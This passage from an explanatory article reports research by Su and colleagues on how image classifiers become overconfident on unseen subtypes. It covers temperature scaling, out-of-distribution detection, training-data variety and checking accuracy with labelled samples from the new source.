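Accuracy fell much further than confidence on new subtypes. On ImageNet, someone who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have expected 82% and got 61%. Fitting temperature scaling on familiar subtypes would have reduced the error only from about 22 points to about 18. Vector scaling did worse than temperature scaling on three of the four datasets.

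Confidence scores also separated correct from incorrect predictions less well on new subtypes, with AUROC falling by 0.05 on iNaturalist and by 0.15 to 0.18 on the other datasets. A threshold set on familiar subtypes would therefore let more errors through.

Su and colleagues then compared new subtypes with ordinary image corruption, such as blur and noise. They adjusted the corruption until it reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. Corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 for the new subtypes. A team that watches for falling confidence is therefore more likely to notice a dirty lens than a new kind of vehicle.

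Standard methods for detecting unusual inputs didn't help much. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar inputs, softmax confidence flagged 12% to 16% of new subtypes on the three ImageNet-based tasks and 6% on iNaturalist. A method based on the network's internal features did slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that a network trained to label every vehicle simply as "vehicle" learns to ignore the differences between them.

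More varied training data reduced miscalibration on new subtypes. For categories with many subtypes in training, such as dogs with 117, the classifiers stayed fairly well calibrated on new ones, but for categories with few, they became very overconfident. To isolate the effect of variety, Su and colleagues increased the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of images per category fixed. The increase in ECE on new subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet also reduced the increase, from 19.2 to 12.8 points on the ImageNet task. They tested only image classifiers, so whether language models behave the same way remains open.

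Calibration can also appear to improve under shift. EfficientNet models trained with Noisy Student tend to be underconfident on ordinary photographs. Image corruption pushes them towards overconfidence, which offsets this bias and can lower ECE. Once temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, their ECE rises with corruption, as it does for other models. A low ECE on one shifted dataset may therefore occur because two opposite errors happen to cancel.

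The most dependable check is a labelled sample from the new source. Several hundred labelled predictions above the threshold are enough to show whether accuracy has fallen by ten points, and users can fit a new temperature or choose a new threshold on the same sample. In tests by Su and colleagues, a temperature fitted on the new subtypes closed most of the calibration gap. But a user would have to find out which inputs were new before applying it, and it would barely change the weaker ranking.
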